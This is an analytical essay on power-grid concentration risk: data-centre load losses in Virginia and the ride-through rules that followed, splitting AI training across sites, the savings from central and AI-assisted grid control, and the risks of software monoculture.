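Many faults on power lines clear by themselves, so breakers automatically reconnect the line to check. This fault was permanent. The breakers reconnected the line at once, then again after about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds. Each attempt briefly lowered the voltage in the surrounding area, as the original fault had, making six dips in about 81 seconds.

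Equipment in data centres measures the incoming voltage and switches the servers to batteries when the voltage leaves a set range. On-site generators then take over. Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW of load at 07:56:33 and another 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. No utility equipment had disconnected these customers, and for each data centre the transfer was a success because the servers kept running.

The power stations were still generating electricity for customers that had disconnected. PJM's measure of the imbalance between generation and demand reached 3,928 MW, and the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, from the normal 60. Voltage rose too, because the lines were suddenly carrying much less power, as they were in Spain before its blackout. PJM says this high voltage set off the second wave of transfers. That is plausible, but the second wave also came ten seconds after the last failed attempt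 to reconnect the line, so the repeated voltage dips may have contributed.

The disturbance did not spread further. Automatic equipment disconnected capacitors that had been holding the voltage up, and operators switched on two reactors to lower it. A nearby power station absorbed 266 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. PJM told generators to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within permitted limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The data centres returned within half an hour. Nobody else seems to have lost power, but a PJM executive told members in September that "this type of operation is unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

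### The same failure two years earlier

A smaller event of this kind occurred in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, investigated it. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, summarises the investigation in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line, and automatic reconnection produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a fifteenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid, and the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz.

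Most of that load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected on the third dip. Many data centres had a scheme that counted dips and, after three within a minute, kept the building on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. Some of the load therefore stayed off the grid for hours. Nobody had designed the counting scheme and the utility's reconnection sequence to work together, although neither was faulty.

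*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the 2024 loss came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations. The largest accounted for only 85 MW. The load was already fairly well divided by site size, and splitting each site in half would have made no difference if both halves kept the same settings. Savalia blames the industry's habit of copying reference designs from one campus to the next. The same kind of common-cause failure tripped Spain's rooftop solar panels, but here the equipment was also in one place, so a single local fault could reach all of it.

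### How much load left in 2026

Published figures for the 2026 event range from about 3,000 to over 4,000 MW, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 MW | Early reports, and close to the first wave alone |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
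| 4,069 MW | The two waves in Dominion's log added together |

Henry's *Large Load Risk* still uses the lowest figure. PJM rounded its total to 3,800 MW in August, and its November figure of "nearly 3.9 GW" matches Dominion's 3,869 MW. Dominion's figure is probably the best estimate, because PJM's total also includes ordinary changes in demand across 13 states. The two waves may add up to more than that because some load had come back before the second one.

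The timing doesn't quite fit, though, because PJM had recorded its whole fall of 3,779 MW by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's log. Metering delays could explain this. Dominion labelled its findings preliminary, so a range of 3,800 to 3,900 MW is safer than any single number.

### Planning for the largest single loss

Grid operators prepare for the sudden loss of the largest power source on their grid. For instance, those in continental Europe jointly hold 3,000 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover two of the largest generating units failing at once.

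Keeping enough reserve to replace the largest generating unit on a grid already discourages concentration. Suppose the largest unit produces 1,000 MW, and the operator keeps 1,000 MW in reserve. If a company then connects a 1,600 MW unit, the operator needs another 600 MW of reserve whenever that unit runs at full output. The operator can buy the reserve, limit the unit's output, or refuse to connect it. All three make a very large unit less attractive, although buying reserve does so only if the company has to pay for it.

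Losing demand is the reverse problem. The operator then needs power stations that can quickly reduce output, or batteries that can start charging. Losing demand seldom worried planners when the largest customers were single factories. The Virginia events changed the definition of a single loss, which now has to include every data centre that would react to the same fault, whoever owns it.

A small grid has more to fear, because the same loss moves its frequency further. In December 2022, faults near Odessa, Texas, removed about 1,600 MW of demand, and the frequency jumped to 60.235 hertz, as Conto (2025), in *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs*, reports. That is about six times as much movement per gigawatt as in Virginia, where PJM belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America. (The Odessa event happened before dawn, when there may have been less generation to steady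 the frequency, and oil and gas sites lost more load than computing sites did.)

ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) sets 3,200 MW as the most demand that the Texas grid can lose at once while keeping its frequency stable. ERCOT's planners had used 2,600 MW in October 2025. The limit depends on how much equipment can respond when the demand is lost, including batteries, which supplied 582 MW of that response in a study described in ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025).

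To see which loads might breach the ceiling, Cheng simulated short circuits at 147 points on the Texas network, with about 20 GW of large loads running at full approved capacity. Four groups of sites could each drop between 5,438 and 5,957 MW after a single fault. The groups' approved capacities add up to about 25 GW, more than the 20 GW in the study, so some sites must belong to more than one group.

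No group yet draws as much as 3,200 MW. If one does, ERCOT may restrict how much power its members use. Since February 2026, every large new site has also had to pass a stability study before it can draw power. If the site could push a possible loss above the ceiling, ERCOT will connect it only with operating limits. This is a sensible way to limit concentration because it restricts how much load one fault can remove rather than the size of any one building or company.

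Generators also bear some of the burden. When data centres near a group of power stations disconnect, the power they were using flows out over the lines to the rest of the grid. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* explains that ERCOT has lowered the permitted flow on some lines to leave room for this, so those power stations sometimes have to produce less.

### Spreading out or riding through

An operator can reduce the possible loss by spreading data centres out, so that one fault reaches fewer of them, or by requiring ride-through, so that those it reaches stay connected. The largest Texas group totals 5,957 MW. Moving half of it beyond the reach of the same fault would cut the possible loss to about 2,980 MW, just under the ceiling. The loss would also fall below the ceiling if sites accounting for 47% of it could ride through the fault.

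Ride-through is the better remedy for existing sites, because nobody will move a finished data centre, but some can ride through voltage dips after a change of settings. Savalia warns, however, that some equipment needs new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and that part of the installed base cannot ride through at all. Owners also have little incentive to make these changes, because a transfer to batteries costs them almost nothing, while a voltage dip that reaches the servers could cost a great deal.

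Spreading data centres out can keep them from reacting to the same voltage dip, because dips are local, but it does not keep them from reacting to the same frequency swing. Every generator and customer on an alternating-current grid shares one frequency, so a large enough swing could disconnect data centres at opposite ends of Texas together if they had the same frequency settings.

Ride-through settings cannot keep a site powered if the fault is on the line that feeds it. Cheng's preliminary method for Texas allows for this by counting such a site towards the 3,200 MW, and sites of 1,000 MW or more join the group that ERCOT may restrict. A common standard can also cause sites to disconnect together. If every site stays connected for exactly a quarter of a second, a slightly longer fault would still disconnect them all. Owners should therefore treat the standard as a minimum and let each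 piece of equipment stay connected for as long as it safely can.

For new sites, it makes sense to combine ride-through with either a size limit or several independent connections. Ride-through addresses the risk that many sites react the same way to a grid disturbance, but only the other two measures address the risk that one failure cuts off a 2 GW campus.

### New rules in Texas, PJM and nationally

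On 4 May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which asks grid companies to take seven steps, such as collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders, and making sure that ordinary faults don't cause the loss of computing load. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) reports that an earlier alert, in September 2025, found that grid companies generally lacked procedures for data centres.

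NERC's May alert required grid companies to reply by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring its advice, and it did not send the alert to data centres. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year. The first set will not include minimum ride-through times, which NERC expects to add in 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November.

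Texas moved sooner. Its rule, which ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out, took effect on 1 August 2026. The voltage requirements closely resemble those in PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Texas: minimum time connected | PJM draft: minimum time connected |
|---|---|---|
| 80–90% | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
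| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

A site may use less power during a deep voltage dip but must generally return to 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Each fault in the two Virginia events lasted less than 0.07 seconds, so a site that met either standard should have stayed connected through any single fault.

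PJM's draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site solely because a certain number of dips has occurred. If a site's equipment needs such a scheme, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, just enough to cover both Virginia events. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) notes that Dominion already asks for six, while American Electric Power, another utility in the region, asks for only two. A site that met only the weaker rule could have disconnected on the third dip, as most of the load did in 2024.

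The rules differ most in how they treat existing sites. Texas exempts those that were running or had approval to draw power by 14 November 2025, along with some whose owners had signed and paid for their connections by then. Data-centre companies had pressed for a later date. The exemption leaves a serious gap, because Cheng found that none of the sites in the four groups met the new standard. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says that exempt sites may have to reduce their power use at times. Such reductions protect the grid, but they rely on operators to manage a concentration that the rule has left in place.

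PJM's proposal, filed on 16 November, would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more, including existing ones. If FERC agrees, it will take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites will have to comply in order to connect, and existing ones will have a year. PJM says the standards would have reduced the effects of the July event, which seems right, provided that the older sites can meet them. Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) reported that a PJM executive argued in August that operators "need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system", but about 10 GW of sites in PJM are already connected.

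The Texas rule may also face a lawsuit, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Industrial customers argue that ERCOT has no authority over retail users of electricity. Even so, Henry reports that a NERC working group has recommended the rule as the baseline for a national standard.

### Data centres as physical targets

Data centres have also come under military attack. At the start of March 2026, during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

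The sites in the Emirates belonged to Amazon's general cloud service and were not giant AI training sites. Amazon had divided that service into three zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that it could survive the loss of any one. The strikes impaired two of them. Zones have to be fairly near one another to keep their data synchronized, which puts them within reach of the same attack. Customers who kept a copy in another country were much better protected.

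Most big grids could manage the sudden loss of one large AI site in an attack, since 1 GW of demand is much less than PJM lost in July. The site's owner and the people who rely on its computing would suffer far more than the grid. A gigawatt site costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so few civilian buildings concentrate as much value. That makes it an attractive target in Bier's terms, and dividing the chips among several sites would reduce what one strike could destroy.

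### Dividing one training run among distant sites

Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, so even very large training runs can be split between separate sites. How hard it is to split a run depends on how often the sites need to combine their results.

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. After each step, the sites have to combine their proposed changes. At two bytes per parameter, each site sends the other about 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If a step takes ten seconds and the chips wait for the transfer, training takes 16% longer. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about five thousandths of a second. Chips that swap results many times within a step still have to be close together, but they can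 be grouped within each site.

The sites can also combine their work less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains alone for about 500 steps before the groups merge their changes. Eight groups did as well as if they had merged at every step, while communicating 500 times less. In the example, the average traffic would fall to about 3 gigabits a second, which is easy to provide. But their largest model had only 400 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence that the method would work equally well with a trillion.

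A developer would also have to pay for fibre, spare parts and staff at several sites, though these would probably cost little compared with the chips. A company that cannot get 2 GW at one site may willingly accept 500 MW at each of four.

For the grid, the benefit depends on how closely the four sites work together. If they merge their results at every step, a software crash at one makes the others wait, and demand could fall at all four within seconds. Distance would still protect the training run from a local fault or a single strike, but the grid operator would have to plan for losing much of the 2 GW at once. Groups that train alone for hundreds of steps between merges would not have to stop together. Ride-through rules don't cover this kind of drop because it starts in the software, not on the grid. Under Egan and Choi's timetable, PJM would develop limits in early 2027 on how quickly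 large computing sites may change their demand. Batteries on site could also help to smooth a sudden fall.

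## The savings that favour central AI control

Dividing a training run among several sites costs an AI developer fairly little, but dividing control of a power grid can cost its customers a great deal, because running a wide area as one system makes electricity cheaper. Advocates of central control can point to five savings. A large operator shares reserves across its area, uses the cheapest power stations wherever they are, pays once to build and check a model, learns from more operating data, and employs security specialists whom small operators cannot afford. Not all of these savings depend on AI, and even fewer require a single AI system to be in charge.

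### Sharing reserves

Grid operators forecast demand and wind and solar output, and keep reserves to cover their errors. Suppose nine neighbouring areas each have forecast errors with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 100 MW, and each keeps enough reserve to cover three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a shortfall will exceed an area's reserve only about once in 740 forecasts. Each area needs 300 MW on its own, so the nine need 2,700 MW in total.

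If the areas pool their reserves, only the error in their combined total matters. One area often has more power than it expected while another has less, so the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 9 × 100², or 90,000, so the combined error has a standard deviation of 300 MW. Covering three standard deviations takes 900 MW, a third of what the areas needed separately.

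Real errors are seldom independent, because the same weather front can surprise several areas at once. If *n* areas each have a standard deviation of *σ*, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is:

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. With a correlation of 0.25, the nine areas have a combined standard deviation of about 520 MW and need about 1,560 MW of reserve, which is still a saving of 42%. With a correlation of 1, they would need the full 2,700 MW, so pooling would save nothing.

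Much of the saving comes from joining the first few areas. With the same correlation of 0.25, three separate groups of three areas would need about 1,910 MW of reserves in total and achieve 69% of the saving from joining all nine, so a region could stay in several parts and keep most of the benefit. The calculation assumes that the lines can carry reserves to whichever area runs short, which they could not do for Texas in February 2021.

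Better forecasts can partly replace pooling. If AI halved forecast errors in every area, the nine areas would need only 1,350 MW in total without pooling, and pooling would save half as many megawatts as before. But if all nine used the same model, their forecasts might start to contain the same errors. A rise in the correlation between areas' errors from 0 to 0.375 would cancel the pool's entire gain from halving them.

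### Cheaper power from further away

A wide area also gives operators more choice of power stations. Suppose one region needs another 300 MW and would have to burn gas at $60 per megawatt-hour to get it, while its neighbour has spare hydropower at $20. A line that brings in the hydropower saves $40 on each megawatt-hour, or $12,000 an hour.

The Western Energy Imbalance Market makes trades like this across the western United States. CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, operates the market. Its software finds cheap power in one area to meet demand in another in real time. CAISO's *Cost savings for participants in both markets continue to grow* reports savings of $520 million for July to September 2026 and $9.6 billion since the market opened in 2014. The trades also use wind and solar power that operators would otherwise have switched off, which has avoided about 1.3 million tonnes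 of carbon dioxide since 2015.

*Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM) benefits and market update* (Bautista Alderete, 2026) attributes the savings to the market's 23 balancing areas, the transfers between them, and the replacement of expensive power with cheaper power. A balancing area is a territory whose operator has to match supply and demand. These gains come from connecting the areas and sharing dispatch. Operators generally choose power stations with mathematical optimisation, which searches for the cheapest combination that keeps the grid within its limits. Such programs do not need machine learning, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, notes that whether they count as AI depends on the definition.

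In May 2026 CAISO opened a second market, in which participants arrange trades a day ahead. CAISO reported savings of about $33 million by the end of September. According to *Western Energy Markets benefits report* (Bautista Alderete, 2026), that total includes reserves as well as energy, so it combines savings from pooling reserves and from cheaper dispatch.

The exact amounts are open to question. CAISO calculates the benefits of its own markets, and its figures are gross, so they leave out what participants spend to join. In August, staff at California's utility regulator asked CAISO to explain discrepancies in its data for the new market (DiGangi, 2026, *CAISO's load-balancing EDAM math doesn't add up, says CPUC staff*). But even half of CAISO's estimate for the older market would be nearly $5 billion in savings.

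Connection can also help when a whole type of power station produces less power than usual. Water levels in the Colorado River basin are historically low, and federal regulators expect better coordination in the West to help make up for the lost hydropower this winter, according to Howland (2026), in *Market reforms bolster grid, may lower costs this winter*.

### One model, more data and scarce staff

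The cost of building and checking an AI model depends little on how many operators later use it. Suppose a forecasting model costs $10 million to build and test, plus $500,000 to install at each utility. Twenty utilities would pay $20 million in total if they shared one model, and $210 million if each built its own.

Checking can be slow as well as expensive. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, which has more than 60 hydroelectric stations, introduced neural networks for short-term demand forecasts in 2023. The IEA reports that the change took two years and that the utility first ran a constrained version, loosening the limits as the model proved reliable. The new models did better on unusual days, such as holidays and very hot days.

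Sharing a model doesn't remove all of this cost, because a model that works on one grid may fail on another. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that a July 2026 panel of practitioners advised checking each use separately in each balancing area. In the example, if half of the $10 million went on checks that every utility had to repeat, twenty utilities sharing a model would pay $115 million. That would still save them 45%, but this is much less than in the first calculation.

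More operating data helps most with rare events. If one transformer in 200 fails each year, a utility with 100 of them sees a failure every two years on average, while one with 10,000 sees fifty a year and can learn the warning signs much sooner. In 2021, South Korea's national grid company, KEPCO, introduced a system that looks for such signs in substations across the country. According to the IEA, it found 59 problems in its first two years, and early action on three of them saved about $22.5 million.

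A small company could learn from the same failures if large companies shared their records, but most aren't required to. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that open-data policies cover only a tenth of the world's electricity consumption. It also cites a survey in which energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle to using more AI.

Staff shortages matter especially in security. Keeping one specialist on duty day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. At $200,000 each, they cost $1 million a year, which is $1 per customer for a utility with a million customers and $100 for one with 10,000. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists workforce limitations among the reasons organisations respond late to failures and contain them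 badly. A small utility can hire an outside security firm, but it then depends on a supplier that many others use too.

Saving on models, data and staff is therefore a good reason to share a service, but a weaker reason to let that service operate everyone's equipment. For example, ten utilities could buy forecasts from one company and still decide separately how to use them.

### How much of the saving comes from AI

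Britain provides a fairly clear example of AI itself saving money. Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit developer, used weather forecasts, satellite images and live solar panel readings to predict solar output. This halved solar forecasting errors for NESO, Britain's system operator, and saved £30 million a year in reserve costs, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). The wires and the market stayed the same, so the saving came from the better forecasts.

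The western US market saved $1.62 billion in 2025, according to CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026). That is about forty times the British figure, though the comparison is rough because the US figure covers a whole market and the British one covers a single forecasting tool. It still suggests that connecting grids has so far saved much more than AI has.

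The largest figures for AI's savings are estimates of what it could save in the future. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* models a future in which existing uses of AI spread through the energy sector and companies overcome many of the present obstacles. By 2035, AI could then save up to $110 billion a year in running and maintaining power stations. It could also free up to 175 GW of capacity on existing power lines, for example by estimating from the weather how much current a line can safely carry, since wind cools the wires. IEA does not present widespread adoption as certain, and most of these uses don't need one central system. Software at a power station can predict when the station's pumps will fail without any connection to the software at other stations.

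Some tools that look like AI mostly do conventional calculation. The European grid operator TenneT developed GridOptions, which suggests how to reroute power by changing the connections inside substations. This can relieve an overloaded line without paying a power station to change its output. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple changes of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. GridOptions found them with fast power-flow calculations, not machine learning.

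Better rerouting could save a lot of money. Germany spent €2.9 billion on managing congestion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Cutting that cost by 10% would save €290 million a year, though a 10% reduction in congestion on the lines might not cut the cost by 10%.

| Saving | Amount | Where it comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western US real-time trading, 2025 | $1.62 billion | Connection and shared dispatch | CAISO |
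| British solar forecasts | £30 million a year | AI | Xinhua |
| Power station operation and maintenance, 2035 | Up to $110 billion a year, modelled | AI, mostly usable plant by plant | IEA |
| Capacity on existing lines, 2035 | Up to 175 GW, modelled | AI | IEA |
| Rerouting with GridOptions | 10–20% less line congestion | Conventional calculation | *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* |

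### What AI does in control rooms

Grid operators use AI much less for running the grid than for planning and maintaining it. The IEA surveyed utilities and system operators from 13 countries for a report published in April 2025. Almost 70% used AI for maintenance and operational planning and 54% for planning new grid equipment, but only 23% used it in real-time operation. The IEA attributes the difference to concerns about reliability. The share using it in real time has probably risen since then, and operators have introduced several new systems.

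**Forecasting** is the most established use. Besides the British and Canadian examples, a hydropower company on the Yalong River in Sichuan, China, launched an AI model in July 2026 for a 10 GW group of hydropower, wind and solar plants. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the model improved forecasts of reservoir inflow by about 5% and cut the time needed for forecasting and planning from an hour or two to about ten minutes. The same platform handles dispatch, monitoring and trading, and the company plans to expand the group to 78 GW by 2035. If one platform still ran the whole group then, a single error could affect more generating capacity than most countries have.

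**AI advice to operators** has grown quickly. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Each day it receives more than 500 new requests to take power stations out of service and 200 for transmission equipment, which take staff about 40 hours to review. The software company OATI has worked with CAISO to build a set of AI agents for this task. Each night, the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, according to Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI. They flag anomalies and show the evidence behind each recommendation, and human reviewers make the decisions.

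European operators also use GridOptions in this way. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes it as the first tool of its kind in real control rooms, where it helps operators plan for congestion a day ahead. Planners at two European operators are testing a newer program for the same job. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) recommends machine learning for forecasts and real-time advice. The US Energy Department is funding similar tools, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

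The most ambitious control-room system in these countries may be in Shenzhen, China, where the local power company has run a large AI model called Lingxi since September 2025. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), describes its first year. The control room for the city's distribution network receives 20,000 to 30,000 alarms a day. Lingxi filters them first, so a dispatcher now watches fewer than 50 signals a day instead of about 750. It also checks written switching instructions in under twenty seconds, which used to take a person about half an hour.

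A filter like this has more influence than the word "advice" suggests, because if Lingxi wrongly removes an alarm, the dispatcher never sees it and can't overrule the decision. The filter may still make the grid safer, since a person who has to read 750 signals will miss some of them. Its safety should be judged by how many serious alarms it removes by mistake, since the total number removed is a poor measure.

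**Automatic action** is rarer. Since early 2026, Lingxi has helped with "self-healing", in which equipment isolates a fault on a 10 kV line and restores power by another route. Successful restorations take 1.5 minutes on average, more than 95% less time than manual switching. It is unclear how much of that saving comes from AI, because self-healing networks can also work with fixed rules. In Japan, Chubu Electric uses machine learning to decide when to adjust the devices that control voltage in areas with a lot of solar power. The IEA reports that this requires 20–70% fewer adjustments than fixed rules, depending on the area.

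AI also increasingly schedules small equipment outside the control room. A "virtual power plant" is a group of batteries, car chargers, air conditioners and similar devices that software coordinates as if they were one power station. China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 GW by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua. In Shenzhen, when Lingxi predicts an overload, the city's control centre tells virtual power plant operators how large an adjustment it needs, and each operator decides how its devices will provide it.

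American operators have been more cautious about automatic control. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, lists many possible uses of AI at PJM but adds, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". One reason is that few utilities can trace what their AI did. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...". New York's regulators also warned in September of a "growing dependency" on AI in utilities, Utility Dive reports.

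None of these deployments puts one AI system in charge of a large transmission grid, so the savings operators have measured so far do not depend on giving AI that much authority. Advocates of central AI control have to argue from savings that nobody has yet demonstrated. Those savings could be large, since a controller that could reroute power within seconds might let operators run lines closer to their limits, though this would also leave less margin for the controller's errors.

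### Economies of scale or market power?

Perrow doubted that large organisations are usually large because they are efficient. He argued that many claimed economies of scale come from market power, such as the ability to set prices, squeeze suppliers or buy up rivals. A true economy of scale raises a company's profits by saving fuel, materials or work. Market power also raises profits, but mostly by moving money from one group to another.

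Perrow's historical evidence is about how firms became large. New England's textile mills grew into giants, he writes, because Massachusetts law favoured the accumulation of capital. Pennsylvania's laws favoured public services such as transport, which left less capital for private ventures, so Philadelphia's firms stayed small. New techniques spread quickly among these small firms as people moved between them. American railways began as hundreds of separate companies, but by 1910 mergers had reduced them to four. Some regional lines had been safer and more efficient than the national ones, yet the giants bought them and neglected their innovations.

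Perrow also studied modern networks of small firms, including those in northern Italy. These firms often had only a few workers, but they passed orders to one another and shared equipment and skills. Together, they could therefore achieve economies of scale that they could not achieve alone.

This evidence shows that small firms can do well together, but large firms may still have a cost advantage. The efficient New England mills made cheap cloth in bulk, while the Philadelphia firms made finer, more expensive fabrics, so the two were not competing to make the same thing at the lowest cost. A small power company can't avoid competing on cost in this way, because it has no finer grade of electricity to sell.

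Perrow's objection does not hold for the savings from pooling reserves and cheaper dispatch. Nine areas with independent errors need 900 MW of reserves if they pool them, instead of 2,700 MW separately, whoever owns them. Replacing gas with spare hydropower also saves fuel.

His argument for networks is stronger. The imbalance market had 24 participants in the second quarter of 2026, according to CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts with first Extended Day-Ahead Market*. Their savings ranged from $72 million for NV Energy to $810,000 for the Turlock Irrigation District in California. They gained from scale without merging into one company. But they all rely on one operator's software to arrange the trades, so a network of separate owners can still concentrate a function they all need in one place.

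Real savings and market power are harder to separate with AI models. Twenty utilities that share a model avoid duplicating the work of building it. But once a supplier has built the model, serving another utility costs very little, so the supplier can undercut any newcomer and raise prices later, when its customers depend on it. Exclusive access to operating data has a similar effect. More data improves the supplier's model, but keeping the data private stops anyone else from building one as good.

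Perrow's argument therefore applies partly to AI. Competition and open data would let utilities keep more of the savings, and might support several good models instead of one. But there is no evidence yet that many small developers could each match the quality of a model built and tested at large scale, and each extra model would still need its own checks, which cost money.

### A break-even test

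Connecting two grids is worthwhile if it saves more than it adds to the expected cost of blackouts. Suppose a link saves $12,000 an hour, or about $105 million a year. This is realistic, since California's share of the imbalance market's savings in the second quarter of 2026 was $26.75 million, or about $12,200 an hour.

Suppose also that a blackout that spreads across the link would cost $5 billion. That figure is an assumption, not an estimate for any particular grid. Cutting the link then pays only if:

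reduction in the yearly chance of the blackout × $5 billion > $105 million

Cutting the link pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a blackout by more than 2.1 percentage points, for example from 3.1% to less than 1%. If such a blackout happens less than once in about 48 years, its yearly chance is below 2.1%, so cutting the link could not pay for itself even if it removed the danger completely.

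The result depends heavily on the cost of the blackout:

| Cost of the blackout | Reduction in yearly chance needed to justify cutting the link |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10.5 percentage points |
| $5 billion | 2.1 percentage points |
| $20 billion | 0.53 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.11 percentage points |

Cutting the link would also make local shortages more likely. If it raised the yearly chance of a $200 million blackout by ten percentage points, the expected annual cost of separation would rise by $20 million. Separation would then pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of the $5 billion blackout by at least 2.5 points, instead of 2.1.

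Operators can measure the savings every hour, but they can hardly measure the risk. As with a single large chemical store, even fifty years without a disaster would be little evidence that the risk is low. This favours connection in any argument about money, whether or not the savings justify the risk.

Opening the link only in dangerous conditions is much cheaper. If operators separated the grids for 100 hours a year, they would lose $1.2 million in savings, and a fall of only 0.024 percentage points in the chance of the $5 billion blackout would offset that loss. Each side would need enough generation to run alone, and operators would have to recognise the danger in time.

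The same test applies to central AI control, but only the extra saving from using one controller instead of several counts. Suppose AI forecasts from a single model save $40 million a year, roughly the British figure, and five independently built models could save $32 million. Using one model for everyone would then save an extra $8 million a year. The single model would not be worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of a $5 billion blackout by more than 0.16 percentage points, which is about one extra blackout every 600 years.

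## Dispersed equipment that shares software, a supplier or an AI model

The break-even test assumed that one shared model could cause a $5 billion blackout across equipment in many places. Shared software can cause such a blackout in several ways, most of which don't require AI. A manufacturer can send the same faulty update to every device it has sold. Devices that depend on the same cloud service can all malfunction when it fails. Or one controller can send them all the same wrong command. In each case, thousands of small machines are effectively one target, even if they are far apart.

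### The argument about software monoculture

Perrow thought the dominance of Microsoft Windows was the internet's main weakness, and *The Next Catastrophe* proposed reducing that dominance. Stockton points out that the federal plan for protecting information technology contained no such measure and relied on Microsoft to help officials write their security policies.

*CyberInsecurity*, by the security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), had already made the case in more detail, comparing reliance on Windows to planting a single crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so someone writing a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) could assume that almost every machine it reached would have the same flaws. A spare computer protects against random faults, such as a worn-out disk, but if it shares the flaw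 that a worm exploits, the owner needs a different kind of computer. Backups have the same limit in the beta-factor model.

Geer and colleagues worried more about ordinary desktop computers, whose owners knew little about security, than about unique systems such as an airport's flight control, which a country can pay experts to guard. The report's publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases. This may explain the report's focus on that company, but it doesn't weaken the reasoning.

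The main reply came out of a US Air Force plan to run almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the plan, which he ran with his Cornell colleague Ken Birman. They argued that the effect of a monoculture depends on the kind of attack:

- **Configuration attacks** exploit a machine that somebody set up badly. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and lock it. If every machine is different, some will almost certainly have mistakes.
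- **Technology attacks** exploit a flaw in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the access that one machine gives another. Diversity can make these worse, since a network with many kinds of machine is more likely to contain a weak one that lets an attacker reach the rest.

The workshop recommended using the single product but varying each copy automatically, for instance by shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually fails on others. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination a "very sensible defense".

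The workshop's report gives two reasons for caution. First, the case for uniformity depends on how common configuration attacks are, and participants had no data on that. Second, shuffling memory typically turns a break-in into a crash. A crash is better than a break-in for a laptop that holds secrets, but crashing a power station's control system may be the attacker's goal.

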